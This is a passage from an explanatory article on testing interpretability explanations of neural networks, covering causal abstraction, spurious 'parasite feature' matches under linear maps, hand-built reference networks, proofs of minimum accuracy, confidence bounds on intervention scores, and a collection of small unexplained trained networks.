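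Testing on new kinds of input can also expose a map that works like a table. In an experiment with language models, flexible maps scored nearly 100% even on untrained models, but the score was low when the test sentences contained only names that were absent from the map's training data. We could easily run the same check in arithmetic by training the map on sums in which i is never 7 and testing it on sums in which i is always 7. Holding out random pairs of inputs would be a weaker check, because the training data would still include every digit in every place.

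### Which maps should count?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem's result in a minimal sense. If some map makes an algorithm match a network, an experimenter can use the map, even a contrived one, to work out how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. They are willing to call this implementation but deny that every such case explains much.

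The example uses two circuits for hierarchical equality with four bits. The first circuit works out whether each pair of bits matches, then compares the two results. The second circuit computes the final answer directly from all four bits. It also records whether the first pair matches, but nothing uses the record.

We can work out the second pair's result from the record and the final answer. If the first pair matches and the answer is "true", the second pair must match too. With this translation, the second circuit counts as an implementation of the first circuit. But changing the record doesn't affect the answer. To set "the first pair matches" to true in the second circuit, an experimenter has to fix the record at true and also rewire the circuit so that the answer depends only on the second pair, which is a much stranger operation than overwriting an activation.

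Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs better than a contrived one does. Suppose a child has learned the task with shapes and faces, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child compares the pairs separately, we should expect them to manage a version with shapes and arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect this. Geiger and colleagues don't name a single class of maps that researchers should allow. The right class may differ between brains and networks, and from one task to another, and they think linear maps are only partly justified.

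This turns a dispute about definitions into something researchers can test, but they can't use it to choose a map before collecting the evidence. Geiger and colleagues also say that contrived maps were strikingly difficult to learn in practice. That was true for the algorithm that keeps the first object's identity, but the reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other two algorithms.

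### Parasite features

Restricting researchers to linear maps rules out the table of results, but not every spurious match. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that needs only two directions. One direction separates inputs by some feature, and the other changes the output when an experimenter moves the activations along it. A linear map can join the two even if they are unrelated in ordinary runs.

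For example, a network that adds two-digit numbers could have a hidden layer that holds two numbers. The first, d, is 1 if the units column produces a carry and 0 if it doesn't. The second, t, is the tens digit of the sum, which already includes the carry. The output depends on t, and no later layer uses d. For 27+64=91, the layer holds d = 1 and t = 9. For 18+11=29, it holds d = 0 and t = 2.

Suppose that someone claims that this layer stores the carry separately and that later layers add it. With the first sum as the base and the second as the donor, swapping the carry should change 91 to 81. Patching d has no effect, which counts against the claim. But a linear map can replace (d, t) with (d, t − d):

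| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Base, after the map | 1 | 9 − 1 = 8 |
| Donor, after the map | 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
| First coordinate swapped | 0 | 8 |
| Base, after reversing the map | d = 0 | t = 8 + 0 = 8 |

The network now answers 81. The swap works for every pair of sums, because t − d is always the sum of the two tens digits without the carry. The claim scores 100%, although the carry is added by reversing the map and never by the later layers.

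The same method also works for a nonsensical claim, such as that a carry is worth 30. If the map subtracts 3d instead of d, the same swap changes 91 to 61. Sutter and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters. They took a direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and could join it to directions that changed the answer by amounts other than 10.

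They prove that an invertible linear map can always join two such directions if the two groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. In the example, no rotation works exactly, because the patch would also depend on the donor's tens digit. If d were 0 or 100 instead of 0 or 1, a very slight rotation would nearly work.

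These matches resemble the hidden pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe, but they don't require a direction that is dormant on ordinary inputs. In the example, t varies from sum to sum, and the network produces the state (0, 8) on ordinary inputs such as 41+42=83, so measuring how unusual the patched activation is would not reveal the problem.

Sutter and colleagues searched for the carry in Llama 3.1 as the model added two-digit numbers. Earlier researchers had failed to find it with rotations, but the swaps worked well once Sutter and colleagues added a linear change to just two of the rotated coordinates. They then moved activations to many points in the plane of those two coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry lay on either side of one diagonal, but moving from one group to the other didn't change the answer. The answer changed by 10 only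 when they moved at right angles to that direction. They repeated the test with whether a subject is singular or plural, a feature that language models are known to use, and found that each input already lay in the region that produced its own output.

Removing both coordinates lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This suggests the model hardly needs the supposed carry to add, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. They didn't study small trained networks, so we don't know how often searches find parasite features in such networks.

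### Running every swap

Small networks allow stricter tests than language models do because researchers can run every possible swap. A perfect score is then conclusive for that map and that set of inputs.

But a complete test can't distinguish between explanations that both pass. The small XOR network has only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and two descriptions pass on all of them. The parasitic map for the carry passes on every pair of two-digit sums. Holding out some digits wouldn't expose it, because the map works just as well on new sums. Changing d without the map does expose it, because the answer then stays the same.

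### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can also build a network whose algorithm they know and check whether a method finds it. Geiger and colleagues describe one for hierarchical equality with four inputs, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The first hidden layer has two ReLU units for each pair. For the first pair, they compute x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so both are 0 if the inputs match. Adding the two gives p, which is 0 for a match and 1 otherwise, and the other two units give q in the same way. The remaining layers compute

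output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

If both pairs match, the output is 0. If neither matches, the total before the ReLU is −1.98, so the output is also 0. If only one pair matches, the output is 0.01. An output of 0 therefore means "true". (The weights of 0.99 have to be negative for this to work.)

A reliable method should find the first pair's result in the first two units, and it should not find results that the network never computes, such as whether x₁ equals x₃. A method that gets either of these wrong is not very trustworthy on a trained network.

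Success on a hand-built network is weaker evidence about trained networks, because trained networks often spread a variable over many units and their parts may interact more. The built-in algorithm also isn't the only correct description of the hand-built network. A description that includes only the first pair's result and combines the rest into one final step would pass every swap too.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

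An explanation can also help prove that a network's accuracy is above some minimum, as Wu and colleagues did for networks that combine shuffles. A checking program computes the minimum from the weights and the explanation, which can take much less computation than running the network on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), develops this method.

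Suppose an explanation shows that the right answer's score leads every other score by at least 5, and that the three parts of the network it leaves out can each reduce this lead by at most 1. The lead is then at least 2 on every input, which proves, without running the network, that it is always right. If each part could reduce the lead by 2, the guaranteed lead would be −1 and the proof would fail, even if the three parts never all reduced the lead by 2 on the same input.

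Gross and colleagues tried this on one-layer transformers without MLPs, trained to find the largest of several numbers. They found that understanding the network better led to shorter proofs, and that the guaranteed minimum could measure how faithful an explanation is. The main obstacle was that small unexplained errors add up, as in the last example. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about what attention writes to the output, and the proofs gave no qualitatively new insights into the networks.

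*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. But two different explanations could yield equally short proofs of the same minimum. The guarantee is also about the network's answers on ordinary inputs, so the method doesn't directly test what would happen after a swap.

### Putting error bars on a score

When a task has too many inputs to test them all, as five-digit addition does, an intervention score is only an estimate. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* gives ways to calculate its uncertainty. The simplest applies when researchers fix the number of swaps, n, in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is no more than

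√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 swaps, the margin of error at 95% confidence is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed score of 95% could correspond to a true score from about 91% to 99%.

This formula doesn't apply if researchers watch the score and stop when it looks good. For that case, the paper provides intervals that remain valid whenever they stop. Its method also lets them concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail, then reweights the results so that the score still refers to the original mix of swaps. In the paper's experiments, intervals that account for how much the results vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer runs than simpler ones.

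The result of a swap test depends on how the swaps are chosen. In one of the paper's experiments, a reduced version of a network for recognising handwritten digits kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the reduced version matched the original in 99.0% of tests. When the chance was 50%, it matched in 68.9%. Both figures are correct, but they measure agreement under different conditions.

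The paper states that such a guarantee doesn't show whether the explanation captures the network's causal structure. With enough swaps, the parasitic map for the carry would receive a certified score close to 100%.

### Tiny networks that nobody has explained

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained, rather than hand-built, networks that perform algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. According to a summary on the site 4o4-ai, the largest network that the researchers thought they more or less fully understood at release had 32 parameters.

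The version of the post on LessWrong, an online forum, acknowledges earlier attempts to fully explain networks, including those trained on modular addition and other group operations. But the Center thinks researchers have put too much effort into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. It also thinks the field is far from able to fully explain the networks in the collection.

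These networks are small enough that anyone can check a proposed explanation against every weight. Because they were trained, success on them would be more convincing than success on a hand-built network. However, they come with no known correct explanations, so if two different explanations of the same network both passed every test, the collection would give no basis for preferring one.
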